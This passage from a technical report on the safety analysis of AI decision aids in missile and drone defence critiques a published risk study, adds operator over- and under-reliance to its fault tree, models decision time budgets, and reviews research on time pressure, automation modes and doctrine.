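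The arithmetic describes the grid for this scenario, but it does not hold for the whole study. In the ship self-defence scenario, a leak of training data to the enemy has low likelihood and critical impact. It scores 5, but the team rated it Moderate.

### Checking the ratings

Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihood and impact levels are their own judgement. They call the risks of their hypothetical system unquantifiable and recommend a quantitative analysis once such aids exist. Judgement is a reasonable starting point if the reasons support the levels, but in several cases they do not.

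The failure to make a time-sensitive decision is rated as having a high likelihood because, in this scenario, the leaders have reached a different solution from the AI. The rating therefore describes how often operators would decide too late if they disagreed with the AI, not how often they would disagree. If they disagreed in one engagement in a hundred, even a very high chance of delay would add little to the overall risk.

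The team also gives two different likelihoods for the aid failing to update its advice. It rates this failure unlikely under late response, because the programmers should have made the aid update continually, but medium under wrong place or time of intercept, because the aid might not follow the same process as the user. Both reasons are about the failure itself, so they don't explain why the ratings differ. Different ratings would make sense if they measured how often the failure leads to each hazard.

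Other reasons do not support the ratings. The team rates the likelihood of a wrong countermeasure calculation as medium-low because the aid will still calculate from the information it has. This suggests the aid will give an answer, but the answer could be wrong. The team rates the impact of limited training as moderate because untrained users bring moderate risk, which is circular.

The study also contains clerical contradictions. The detailed text rates a wrong misfire calculation as a High risk, but the summary table rates it as Moderate. The summary is probably wrong, because every other failure mode in the study with medium-high likelihood and critical impact is rated High. The failure to provide a timely recommendation is rated Low in the detailed text but appears in both the Low and the High lists at the end of the chapter. The concluding chapter first describes conflicting guidance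 as a medium-likelihood problem with minor impact, then a few pages later gives the operators' trust deficit a medium-low probability and severe consequences. Anyone who cites these ratings should use the detailed entries and include the likelihood and impact with each rating.

A more serious problem with the overall rating is that the team averaged the 15 ratings to conclude that the scenario's risk was Moderate. If Low counts as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3, the average is about 2.1. But a single High failure could be enough to let the warhead through, and the Low ones do nothing to prevent that. The average also depends on how many minor entries the analyst lists. Without the four Low entries it would be about 2.5, slightly closer to High than to Moderate, even though the aid and its crew would be the same. Reporting the worst entries, or estimating the chance that at least one path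 leads to the mishap, is more informative.

The study separately lists hazards common to all computer systems and rates user error as highly likely but minor in impact, because the AI will be making the recommendations. That rating assumes that the recommendations are correct and that the user follows them. But the user may be the last person able to stop a wrong recommendation, and a user who rejects a correct one could let a nuclear warhead through. In the study's own ballistic-missile ratings, the most serious entry is a user's failure to decide in time.

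The same assumption appears in the study's general model of an engagement, which lists failure to follow a "command recommendation" as a safety concern. The team classifies this as an adversarial attack and suggests an insider threat as a possible explanation. That category would include both sabotage and an operator's decision to reject bad advice for good reasons.

### Adding the over-reliance branch

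Several of the AI entries in the tree describe the aid miscalculating something or leaving old advice in place, but no entry covers an operator who follows that wrong advice. Operators in this scenario choose between the aid and their CONOPS, so a bad recommendation cannot launch an interceptor unless somebody acts on it. Leaving that step out amounts to assuming that operators always follow wrong advice, even though the scenario is about operators who do not trust the aid.

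The researchers were aware of over-reliance. In a poster from the same research project, Johnson and colleagues list both operators who trust the system too much and operators who trust it too little. Cruz and colleagues also warn about over-reliance in their conclusions. They use the example of the Vincennes, citing Jai Galliott, who blames overconfidence in Aegis and a poor interface. The evidence for any trust failure in that case is unsettled.

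Under-reliance is also harder to find in the tree than the scenario's subject would suggest. None of the 15 entries describes operators rejecting right advice. The closest is "conflicting recommendations", but a conflict can end in four ways:

| | The CONOPS response would work | The CONOPS response would fail |
|---|---|---|
| The aid's advice would work | Either choice succeeds if the operators make it in time | Rejecting the aid lets the warhead through (under-reliance) |
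| The aid's advice would fail | Following the aid lets the warhead through (over-reliance) | Both choices fail |

In the top-left case, where both plans are good, the operators can still miss the engagement if they spend too long choosing between them.

A repaired tree should therefore include what the operators do with the advice. In the version below, capital letters mark the AND gates.

Mishap: the warhead reaches its target. Any one of four hazards is enough.

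- Late response
  - The operators take too long to decide, although the aid advised them in time.
  - The aid advises too late, AND the operators wait for it when they could have acted without it.
- Ineffective countermeasure
  - The operators reject the aid's advice, AND the response they choose instead fails.
  - The aid miscalculates the countermeasure or mishandles a misfire, AND the operators follow its advice, AND nobody corrects the error in time.
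- Wrong object selected
  - The operators reject the aid's choice, AND they pick the wrong object themselves, perhaps because of outdated CONOPS or limited training.
  - The aid picks the wrong object, perhaps because of a sensor fault it did not detect, AND the operators follow its advice, AND nobody corrects the error in time.
- Wrong place or time of intercept
  - The operators reject the aid's plan, AND their own plan misses.
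  - The aid's plan is wrong or out of date, AND the operators follow it, AND nobody corrects the error in time.

Second mishap: the defenders fire at something that is not an attack.

- The aid wrongly reports an attack, AND the operators accept this, AND nobody stops the interceptor.
- The aid correctly advises holding fire, AND the operators fire anyway, AND nobody stops the interceptor.

In the branches that begin with operators rejecting the aid, a failure counts as under-reliance only if the aid's advice would have worked. If the advice would also have failed, the operators were right to reject it but needed a better plan of their own. The tree covers only decisions, so an analyst would still have to add mechanical failures and ordinary misses.

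The second mishap is included because the original tree assumes the attack is real. Its stated harms include collateral damage from the interceptors, but all four of its hazards are ways of failing to stop a genuine missile. In the ship scenario, the team does draw a tree for attacks on harmless drones, but it comments that such an attack "may not pose an inherent safety concern" and worries mainly about retaliation. That may be true of uncrewed surveillance drones, but it would be dangerous to assume the same of aircraft with people on board.

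Adding the operators' part also changes the probabilities in the tree. Suppose, for illustration, that the aid gives wrong advice in one engagement in 50 and that operators follow half of its wrong recommendations. If nobody corrects the errors, over-reliance causes a failure in one engagement in 100. The original tree leaves out how often operators follow wrong advice, so it cannot show what would happen if training or a better display reduced that rate.

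The figure of one half may also be too optimistic. In this scenario the aid and the leaders use the same sensor data. If a sensor fault misleads the aid, the operators may see the same faulty data and find nothing wrong with its advice. They might then follow nearly every wrong recommendation the fault produces, bringing the failure rate close to one in 50. The tree should show such a common-cause failure as one event that feeds both conditions, since multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would understate the risk. The study proposes programming the aid to follow the CONOPS as a remedy for conflicting recommendations, but this could add another common cause, because a mistake in the CONOPS would then appear in both plans.

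Each engagement mode needs its own version of the tree. Under a veto arrangement, "the operators follow its advice" becomes "the operators do not stop it", which includes cases where they are distracted, confused about the mode or still discussing what to do.

### Why a security framework fits poorly

Cruz and colleagues traced the failure modes using a military safety standard but rated them using Special Publication 800-37, a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Organisations use the framework to choose, assess and monitor the controls that protect their information systems. US military software must go through this process before it can operate, so an aid's developers would need to do this work anyway. Cruz and colleagues describe the result as software that is safe "from a security perspective".

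Security analysts mainly check whether information stays confidential, accurate and available. All three conditions can hold during a trust failure, such as when an authorised crew rejects a correct recommendation that the aid sent over a secure network. These criteria are therefore little help in judging how likely the rejection was or how much harm it could do.

This emphasis shapes the study's list of ten common hazards, which has separate entries for encryption failure, weak access controls, insider threats and network attacks, but only one for all honest mistakes by users, including those caused by poor training. Security and safety still overlap, because an enemy who corrupts the aid's data could cause the same bad recommendation as a programming mistake. In the repaired tree, such an attack would be one of the causes of wrong advice.

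### What the military safety standard requires

MIL-STD-882, the standard that Cruz and colleagues used for their tracing, is the better basis for rating these failures. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which introduced revision E, describes the standard as a generic method for identifying, classifying and mitigating hazards. Gill's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) divides the process into eight elements. The developers document their approach, identify the hazards, assess the risks, choose measures to reduce them, and implement those measures. They then verify that the measures worked, obtain formal acceptance of the remaining risk, and manage that risk for as long as the system is in service.

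Like the NIST-based method, the standard combines an outcome's severity with its probability, but it defines severity by physical harm, damage and loss. Its worst category, catastrophic, includes any hazard that could cause a death. All four hazards in the missile scenario end with a warhead reaching its target, so all four are catastrophic and differ only in probability. In the standard's risk matrix, a catastrophic hazard is at least a Medium risk unless the developers have eliminated it. A failure mode can still be a rare or minor contributor to such a hazard.

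The standard also requires developers to place software in one of five categories according to how much control it has. The more control it has and the worse the possible harm, the more thorough the analysis and testing must be. The second-highest category includes software that only displays information, if an operator must respond immediately with a set action to prevent a mishap. So if a missile defence crew has time only to act on an aid's advice, the standard gives little support to a developer who argues that the aid needs less testing because it only gives advice.

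The current version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is revision E with Change 1. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited revision E in a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, and that revision F would follow if the group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved.

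Change 1 matters for the second mishap in the repaired tree. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) explains that the change was meant to bring the reduction of civilian harm into the standard. The Pentagon plan behind it called for safety reviews to consider features such as a planned way to abort a weapon after launch. Hales also lists ten elements that any replacement would need, including hazard analysis that covers hardware, software and the human. The working group rejected one industry standard partly because it gave too little guidance on this.

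The standard still fits missed engagements awkwardly. It defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional harm, but an enemy who fires a missile intends the harm. A programme office could reasonably treat a missed engagement as a performance shortfall and leave it to a different team, so that only false engagements went through the formal safety process. Since over-reliance and under-reliance can each cause either outcome, the two teams could push the design in opposite directions. Analysing both mishaps together is safer for an aid of this kind, even if different officials accept the remaining risks.

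### Looking for unsafe control actions

A fault tree can include only the mishaps and causes that its builders think of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed from her accident model STAMP, offers a more systematic way to find them. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and draws a diagram of who or what controls what, including the information that comes back to each controller. The next step is to take each command in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA provides four possibilities. Applied to the operators' order to launch in the missile scenario, they give these results:

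| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is necessary | The operators cannot choose between the aid and the CONOPS, so they order no launch |
| Somebody gives it when it is harmful | The operators launch at a decoy, or at a rocket that is not part of an attack |
| Somebody gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operators launch after the last moment at which an interceptor could reach the missile |
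| It stops too soon or continues too long | The operators stop firing because the aid has reported a miss as a kill |

Two of these examples are not in the original tree. A launch at a harmless rocket is a false engagement, and none of the study's hazards for this scenario covers that. A miss reported as a kill is in the study's general list of safety concerns but not among the 15 entries for the missile scenario.

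The analyst then asks why a sensible operator might give each unsafe order. Operators might launch at a decoy because the display marked it as the warhead and the aid had been right in every exercise they could remember. They might order no launch because the aid had raised several false alarms that month. This step gives the analyst over-reliance and under-reliance as explanations for particular orders, along with what the operators had seen that made each order seem reasonable.

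An analyst can use STPA to find a problem even when nothing has broken. In the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director ordered his launchers to ready, and a launcher did what its automatic mode required. A fault tree that listed only broken components and operators' errors of judgement could easily miss that combination. An analyst using STPA would examine "bring the launchers to ready" as a command and ask when it would be harmful.

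The control diagram also includes the commanders above the operators, who control how the operators fight by issuing the CONOPS. A failure to update the CONOPS therefore counts as an unsafe action by the commanders, which is more accurate than listing it as a user failure.

STPA's main drawback is that it does not produce probabilities. It can generate a long list of unsafe actions without showing which deserve attention first, so the results still need a rating method such as the one in MIL-STD-882. The list also depends on the diagram, so an analyst who leaves out the people who set the aid's classification criteria is unlikely to find their mistakes.

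### Examining the exchange between operator and aid

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a more recent method that focuses on exchanges of information between a person and a machine. It is intended for early design work, when changes are still easy to make. The analyst draws the person and the machine as two parallel decision loops, each with the stages observe, orient, decide and act. Wherever a line crosses from one loop to the other, the analyst considers general ways that exchange could fail, adapts them to the system, and traces their causes and effects through the diagram.

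The method uses two sets of questions. The first covers the person's intent and whether they use the output as the designer meant them to. Departures from that use include misuse and disuse. The second covers the machine's accuracy and bias, whether the same input always gives the same output, whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the output, how the machine handles uncertainty, and how well it performs near its design limits.

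The worked example is an invented air traffic control aid that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the schedule. One possible failure is that controllers cannot understand the recommendation. If this keeps happening, they may begin to ignore the aid, which is disuse. They may also accept the recommendation without understanding it, which is misuse. Larwood and colleagues trace this failure to two possible causes: unusual data near the limits of the aid's design, and a landing sequence that keeps shifting in response to small changes in the input.

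The missile scenario has the same kind of exchange when the aid displays its recommendation and the operators look at it. Suppose the sensors are tracking two objects that look almost alike, and each new set of radar data makes the aid switch its choice between them. The tree in Cruz and colleagues' study has an entry for an aid that does not update its advice, but none for one that updates it too often. An operator who sees the choice change several times might reject the aid and return to the CONOPS. Another might accept whichever object the aid is recommending when time runs out. If the display also shows no measure of confidence, neither operator can tell whether the choice is based on good evidence or is close to a guess.

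A single fault in the aid can cause both over-reliance and under-reliance, so the two may need a shared remedy even though they are on separate branches of the fault tree. If an unstable recommendation causes both, training operators to trust the aid more would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. A more stable recommendation could reduce both, as long as the aid still responded quickly enough to real changes.

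The only evidence for the method is that invented example, and the method has no fixed procedure for tracing a failure's effects. It covers only exchanges between person and machine, so it could miss a dispute between two officers or a CONOPS that was wrong before the engagement began. Larwood and colleagues present the method as a supplement to human-factors engineering and system safety.

The two sets of questions are most useful after the analyst has used STPA to find the dangerous orders and drawn the tree. Wherever the tree has "the operators follow the aid's advice" or "the operators reject the aid's advice", the analyst can use the questions to find what in the exchange might lead them to do so. A cause that appears under both sets, such as the unstable choice between two objects, should go into the tree as one event connected to both branches.

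## Working out how much time the operator has

A crew can recognise the threat, see that the aid has chosen the wrong countermeasure and pick a better one, but the missile will still get through if their order goes out ten seconds too late. To estimate that risk, an analyst has to work out how much time the engagement allows and how much the crew will need.

### Drawing the timeline

It is easiest to work backwards from the last useful launch, which is the latest moment at which an interceptor can leave its launcher and still stop the threat. Suppose a ship detects a missile 30 km away, flying at Mach 3, or about a kilometre a second. The interceptor must hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship and needs 7 seconds to fly that far. The missile reaches the 5 km mark 25 seconds after detection, so the last useful launch comes at 18 seconds. If passing the order and firing take 3 seconds,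 the last useful decision comes at 15 seconds.

The analyst then works forward from detection. The sensors take time to build a track, and the aid takes time to identify it and produce a recommendation. If the recommendation arrives at 8 seconds, the operator has 7 seconds to notice it, check it and decide. This time budget, the interval between the recommendation's arrival and the last moment when acting on it still works, is less than a quarter of the 30 seconds the missile takes to reach the ship.

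Some delays are easy to overlook. The general engagement model by Cruz and colleagues includes an interceptor that takes too long to bring online and a report of a miss that arrives too late for a second shot. The second shot needs its own timeline, starting with the kill assessment.

The engagement mode also changes the deadline. If the aid fires unless somebody vetoes the shot, the operator's time ends when the aid launches the missile, which may be well before the last moment when a launch would be useful. A crew that can abort the missile in flight has a second, later deadline, and the timeline should show both.

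A faster aid leaves the crew more time to check its recommendations, but it can also give them more to check. *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* (Henley, 2025) describes DASH 2, a US Air Force experiment in which machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the next experiment, DASH 3, AI tools produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The best tools' plans were viable 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people.

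That comparison is between the best machines and typical human performance. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Air Force training does not usually cover this kind of scenario, which may have put the people at a further disadvantage. The Air Force's account of DASH 3 gives no figure for how long operators took to check the plans. One participant described some of them as "about 80% solutions", so somebody still had to find what was missing and add it.

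### What disagreement costs

People take different amounts of time to check the same kind of recommendation, so the analyst needs a spread of times as well as a typical one. A lognormal distribution is a reasonable first choice because it allows no negative times and puts most checks near the typical time, with a few taking much longer.

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from a real system. The window from detection to the last moment when a decision is useful is 60 seconds. The aid's advice arrives after 10 seconds, which leaves a time budget of 50 seconds. The median checking time is 20 seconds when the operator's own view agrees with the aid's, and 40 seconds when it differs, because the operator then looks for more evidence or consults somebody. The log-spread, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the times, is 0.6 in both cases.

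The chance of a late decision is

P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(B / m) / s)

where B is the time budget, m the median checking time, s the log-spread, and Φ the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. When operator and aid agree, B / m is 2.5, its natural logarithm is 0.92, and dividing by 0.6 gives 1.53. About 6% of a normal distribution lies above that point. The same steps give the other results:

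| Window | Time budget | Late when operator and aid agree | Late when they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 50 seconds | 6% | 36% |
| 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 50% | 88% |

With these figures, the mean checking time during a disagreement is 48 seconds, just inside the 50-second budget, but more than a third of these decisions are late, so an analyst who checked only the mean would miss the problem. To keep late decisions to 5%, the crew would need about 54 seconds after the advice arrives when they agree with it, and about 107 seconds when they don't.

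The time available does not depend on whether the operator eventually makes the right choice. Suppose the aid correctly advises firing at a hostile missile, and a distrustful operator spends 55 seconds confirming the recommendation before accepting it. The engagement is lost, but an analyst whose log records only whether operators accepted or rejected each recommendation would count this as a success for trust.

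The delay when operators disagree with the aid suggests a trust deficit if the aid is reliable in the situation at hand and they check it as though it were not. If the aid is often wrong about tracks of this kind, the extra 20 seconds may prevent a false engagement. A distrustful crew may also take longer over advice they agree with, which would raise the 6% as well.

If the operator and the aid disagree in one engagement in ten, the operator decides late in about 9% of all engagements with a 60-second window, up from 6%. Nearly two in five of those late decisions occur in engagements where the two disagree.

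Handling several tracks at once can use up the time budget even when the operator doesn't disagree with any recommendation. If three recommendations arrive together and the operator spends 20 seconds on each of the first two, only 10 seconds remain for the third. Even if the operator agrees with it, the decision will be late about 88% of the time.

In a real analysis, the checking times should come from exercises with the crews who will use the aid. Exercise logs have no decision time for an engagement in which nobody decided. If the analyst drops those cases, the data will omit the slowest checks and make the crews look faster than they are. The low stakes of an exercise may also shorten the times. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on diagnosis with AI support, participants facing higher stakes took significantly longer than those facing lower ones.

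### When the advice goes out of date

So far we have assumed that the best response stays the same while the operator deliberates. In practice, a missile may pass out of one launcher's range or an approaching aircraft may turn away, so that advice that was right when it arrived is wrong by the time the operator accepts it.

This can happen because the aid fails to recalculate, so the display still shows the old recommendation. It can also happen because the aid recalculates without alerting the operator, who goes on checking a recommendation that has already been replaced. Cruz and colleagues group both problems under one failure mode, "failure to update". An analyst should separate them, because a faster algorithm might fix the first problem but would not help with the second.

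Their proposed remedy is a response-time standard, under which the aid updates its advice and alerts the operator if they do not answer within a set time. This deals with stale advice but can make late responses more likely. Suppose the recommendation in the 60-second example changes 25 seconds after the first one arrived. The deadline has not moved, so the operator has to start checking again with 25 seconds left. They will be late about 36% of the time if they agree with the new advice and about 78% of the time if they disagree. Part of the first check may still be useful, which would lower those figures, but a change of target or identity could make most of it irrelevant.

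Each recommendation therefore needs an expiry time on the timeline, the moment when it stops being the best available response. The expiry should depend on the track and the interceptors, not on how long the operator has been silent. A fixed refresh interval could replace advice that is still good or leave bad advice on the screen until the interval ends.

Stale advice also makes incidents harder to code. An operator who accepts an expired recommendation has followed wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance even though the aid was right a few seconds earlier. Rejecting it may look like under-reliance if the log keeps only the original version. The analyst should compare the operator's action with both the advice on the display and the actual situation at that moment.

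Waiting can also improve the advice, as it probably would have in the Tornado shootdown. A timeline should mark when new evidence is likely to arrive as well as when the options run out.

### What time pressure does to reliance

Time pressure might make people rely on an aid more in general, which would help when the aid is reliable and do harm when it is not. Or it might only make them check its advice less carefully, so they become worse at telling good advice from bad without following more of it overall.

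There is fairly direct evidence that operators check automated advice less well under time pressure. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice on assigning uninhabited vehicles to missions. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a heavier workload. A more transparent aid improved their accuracy but did not offset the effect of the shorter deadline, perhaps because an explanation also takes time to read.

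The most detailed recent result comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with advice from an AI model that was accurate on about half the images. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

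On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the average weight they gave the AI's advice rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a modest but statistically significant increase. But in each condition, they abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice in 19 out of 280 cases. When they made this mistake, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it.

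The larger errors are hard to translate into air defence, where an operator either fires or does not, so the unchanged count of 19 may be more relevant there. But that count is too small to rule out a real difference. Rosbach and colleagues make the same point, and add that pressure in a clinic usually comes from a heavy caseload rather than a countdown. Missile defence can involve both kinds of pressure.

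*Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a way to measure reliance on AI, refers to "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance on external tools, but Rosbach and colleagues call the findings mixed. *Offloading Score* tests its measure by giving programmers either one hour or four hours for a task and expecting higher scores from the one-hour group. Since the test assumes that time pressure increases reliance, a positive result would not be independent evidence that it does.

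Other work supports the more cautious reading. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people were more likely to change their minds and accept the AI's advice when they had more time. In *Raising the Stakes*, people who took longer were less likely to follow correct advice and more likely to reject wrong advice. The link between taking longer and rejecting wrong advice largely disappeared in the high-stakes group. The study recorded these times but did not control them, so difficult cases could have caused both the longer times and the different choices.

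It also matters whether the AI advises before or after the operator makes a judgment. One experiment cited in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* found that under time pressure, people responded faster, with similar accuracy, when the AI's advice came before their own first judgment. In a luggage-screening experiment that allowed 4.5 or 9 seconds per X-ray, time pressure worsened results with the aid when the advice came first, but not when it came after the person's own inspection. Giving advice first may save time but remove an independent check, and the two experiments differ on how much that loss harms performance.

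Evidence from military tasks is limited. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied planners matching missiles to missions and found that under time pressure they used the automation significantly more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. More frequent use does not necessarily mean that the planners accepted more of the automation's answers.

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, who played drone operators deciding whether to attack. They had 15 or 4 seconds per decision, with or without AI advice. They attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong and 60% of the morally difficult ones. The paper reports no significant effect of time pressure or AI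 advice on those rates.

Participants did feel less responsible. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 73 to 71 under the shorter deadline, and from 75 to 69 when they had AI advice. Salatino and colleagues suggest that this fits the idea that pressure leads to over-reliance. However, they did not report how often participants followed right or wrong advice, and a person can feel less responsible while making the same choices. When participants ran out of time, the experiment moved on to the next case. The paper does not give the number of these timeouts, which would have been the most useful figure for a lateness analysis.

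An analyst can reasonably assume that a short deadline will weaken checking, but not that it will increase reliance by the same amount for every crew and aid.

The experiments also suggest a limit to the lateness calculation, which assumes that checks take just as long when the window shrinks. People who can see a deadline usually hurry, as the pathologists did. The 88% is therefore the share of decisions that would be late if the crew still checked as thoroughly as before. A real crew would probably be late less often, but it would base more of its decisions on shortened checks.

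### Whether to automate when time is short

If a crew cannot check a recommendation properly before the deadline, one option is a more automated mode, as Johnson and colleagues suggest. In the illustrative figures, a 30-second window makes half the decisions late even when the crew agrees with the aid, so requiring consent loses half the engagements the aid got right.

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a US Navy commander, makes the case more forcefully, arguing that US policy on human judgment rests on outdated assumptions about how much time operators have. It opens with a fictional attack on the destroyer Nitze in the South China Sea. The ship's Aegis system could have responded on its own, but the crew had set it to wait for permission, as was standard in peacetime. When the alarm sounded, supersonic missiles were less than five seconds from hitting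 the ship.

The story shows how requiring the operator's consent could sink a ship, but Montgomery wrote it so that the missiles are real. She notes that an accidental launch in those waters could look to China like an American attack. A more automatic mode would have saved the ship in the story, but on another day it might fire at a false track and start a war.

A simple calculation shows what the choice turns on. Let h be the share of the aid's recommendations to fire that are right, q the share of right recommendations that the crew would approve too late, M the harm from a missed engagement and F the harm from a false one. Assume that under consent, the crew agrees with all the right recommendations and stops all the wrong ones. The automatic mode then does less harm if

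h × q × M > (1 − h) × F

With a 30-second window, q is 0.5. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the automatic mode is better once more than two-thirds of the aid's recommendations to fire are right. If a false engagement is ten times as harmful as the other error, the threshold is about 95%. With a 60-second window, the threshold is about 94% for equal harm and 99.4% for the ten-to-one case. Real crews miss some wrong advice and argue with some right advice, so the true thresholds would be lower.

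The case for automation therefore gets stronger as time gets shorter, as Johnson and colleagues claim, but only if h stays high. The main difficulty is that a sudden attack may also involve jamming, many simultaneous tracks or tactics missing from the aid's training data, so the aid could be least reliable when the crew has least time to check it. Johnson and colleagues warn that AI systems can behave unexpectedly, and that the root causes of failure may be hard to detect, predict or prevent. They also say that adaptive levels of autonomy still need research.

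Changing modes during an engagement adds the risk of a mode error like the one in the F/A-18 shootdown. In that case, the software had been in automatic mode all along. An aid that switched modes by itself when a timer ran out would give the crew even less warning.

It seems safer for a commander to choose the mode before an attack, when there is time to think, and to limit automatic fire to narrow classes of track. The choice would depend on the expected threat and the number of friendly and civilian aircraft nearby. Choosing in advance would not fully solve Montgomery's problem, because her crew also did so and chose wrongly.

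### If nobody answers

Every aid has a default, whether or not its designers chose it. In the 30-second example, the crew misses the deadline in 88% of disagreements, and the default then applies, which is to hold fire under consent and to fire under veto. The operator has formal authority in both cases but seldom has time to use it.

To deal with stale advice, Cruz and colleagues propose that the aid refresh its recommendation when the operator does not respond, but they don't specify what happens if the operator never responds. If the aid only keeps refreshing, the window eventually closes without a launch, so the default is to hold fire. In their scenario, that lets the warhead through. Firing by default could also be disastrous if the reported attack were false.

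The default should depend on what the track might be if the aid is wrong. Holding fire is the better default for any track that could plausibly be a crewed aircraft. Firing is easier to defend as the default during a war, in airspace closed to other traffic, when several independent sensors have confirmed that the track is a ballistic missile. The aid's classification alone is not enough to justify that default, as both Patriot shootdowns showed.

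An intermediate default can sometimes give the crew more time. The aid could prepare a launcher without firing, provided that readying it cannot trigger a launch. If the interceptor has a reliable abort command, the aid could launch it and the crew could finish checking during its flight. If the crew then did nothing, the interceptor would continue to its target, so they would need to know that they still had to decide whether to abort and how many seconds they had left.

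## Checking doctrine and training

A crew with plenty of time can still reject good advice because its written rules require it to. Suppose an aid recommends firing at a drone that the crew's identification criteria class as harmless. The crew holds fire, and the drone hits the base. This would count as under-reliance in the log. But the operator may have thought the aid was probably right and followed the rules anyway. In that case the operator did not lack trust, and training the crew to trust the aid more would leave the bad rule in place.

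Doctrine can also produce what looks like over-reliance. If standing orders tell a crew to leave the system in automatic mode, an analyst can infer little about their trust from the fact that they left it there. The analyst should therefore check whether the rules allowed the operator to do anything else, and look for a trust failure only if they did.

### How doctrine and the aid come to disagree

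Cruz and colleagues list "outdated" and "incorrect" CONOPS as separate failure modes, and the two need different checks. An outdated rule was right when it was written, but the threat, the equipment or the airspace has since changed. An incorrect rule never worked, perhaps because its writers borrowed it from a different system. A yearly review limited to what has changed would probably catch the outdated rule and miss the incorrect one.

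Revision can also make doctrine worse. According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in a more cluttered sky where mistaken identity is more likely. When the Army fielded it in 1984, crews were instructed not to use the automatic mode. After Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles in that mode during the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to rely on the mode. By 2002, as Kahn and colleagues note in their 2024 brief, official guidance made automatic engagement the default. This suited ballistic missiles but was less safe around friendly aircraft than the original guidance.

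A disagreement may also arise because the aid uses an older or different version of the doctrine. Cruz and colleagues imagine two aids helping to defend the same airfield. One follows the overall defence plan and recommends dealing with enemy bombers. The other follows a local plan and gives priority to the cruise missiles the bombers have launched. This can happen even if both plans are up to date. An operator who rejects one aid's advice is choosing between two sets of priorities, and commanders should settle that conflict.

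The study's ratings probably understate how often doctrine is out of date. The team considers outdated CONOPS unlikely because the Pentagon requires an update at least once a year. But it considers incorrect CONOPS or training fairly likely because people do not always follow update and training standards. If they skip updates, outdated CONOPS can't be rare. Even yearly updates made on time may be too infrequent, since the team recommends updating a ship-defence aid's data on enemy tactics at least monthly. Just before a yearly update, the aid's data could be nearly a year newer than the crew's CONOPS.

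### Comparing the rules with the aid

The analyst can look for these problems before an engagement in four steps:

1. Compare versions. Record the date and issue of the published doctrine, any local orders that modify it, the material the crews trained on, and the rules and data in the aid.
2. Replay the same scenarios through the written rules and through the aid. The person applying the rules should see only what a crew would have seen at each moment and should follow the text literally, because an experienced operator may quietly work around a bad rule. The scenarios should include some from the period when the doctrine was written and some recent ones.
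3. List every disagreement, including those over timing or the choice of weapon. Take a sample of the agreements too, because an error that the rules and the aid share will not appear on a list of disagreements.
4. Ask an independent judge which response would have worked. The judge should know what the object really was, and should not have written the doctrine, built the aid or report to anyone who did. A separate note should record whether each response was reasonable on the information available at the time.

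The pattern of results points to a cause:

| Result of the replay | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The rules work on old scenarios but fail on recent ones | Outdated doctrine | Revise the rules |
| The rules fail on both old and recent scenarios | Doctrine wrong from the start | Find the false assumption and rewrite the rules |
| The disagreement disappears when the aid uses the current doctrine | The aid uses another version | Update the aid, if the current doctrine is right |
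| The versions match and the rules work, but the aid fails | A fault in the aid | Correct the aid or restrict its use |
| The rules and the aid both work, but crews reject the advice | Possible trust deficit | Find out what the crews have seen the aid do |

Finding the last pattern requires crews to run the scenarios as well. The third pattern can take longer to confirm if the aid uses machine learning, because its developers may have to retrain it before anyone can see whether the disagreement disappears.

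In a replay, the recorded enemy can't react to a different decision, so the comparison is most reliable for the first choice in each engagement. Much of the doctrine is also likely to be secret, so fewer people can act as independent judges.

### A rule older than the drone

For example, suppose a base's crew must hold fire on any track slower than 150 km/h until it comes within 1 km. When the staff wrote this rule, the slow drones near the base carried only cameras. The enemy then introduces an attack drone that flies at 140 km/h. From 1 km away, it reaches the base in about 26 seconds. If the crew needs 30 seconds to confirm the track, launch an interceptor and hit the drone, they will fail even if they follow the rule perfectly.

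The analyst replays 60 recorded tracks, half of them from before the new drone appeared, and the judge checks the agreements as well as the disagreements:

| | Older tracks | Recent tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks replayed | 30 | 30 |
| Disagreements in which the rule was right | 2 | 2 |
| Disagreements in which the aid was right | 0 | 7 |
| Agreements in which both were wrong | 0 | 1 |

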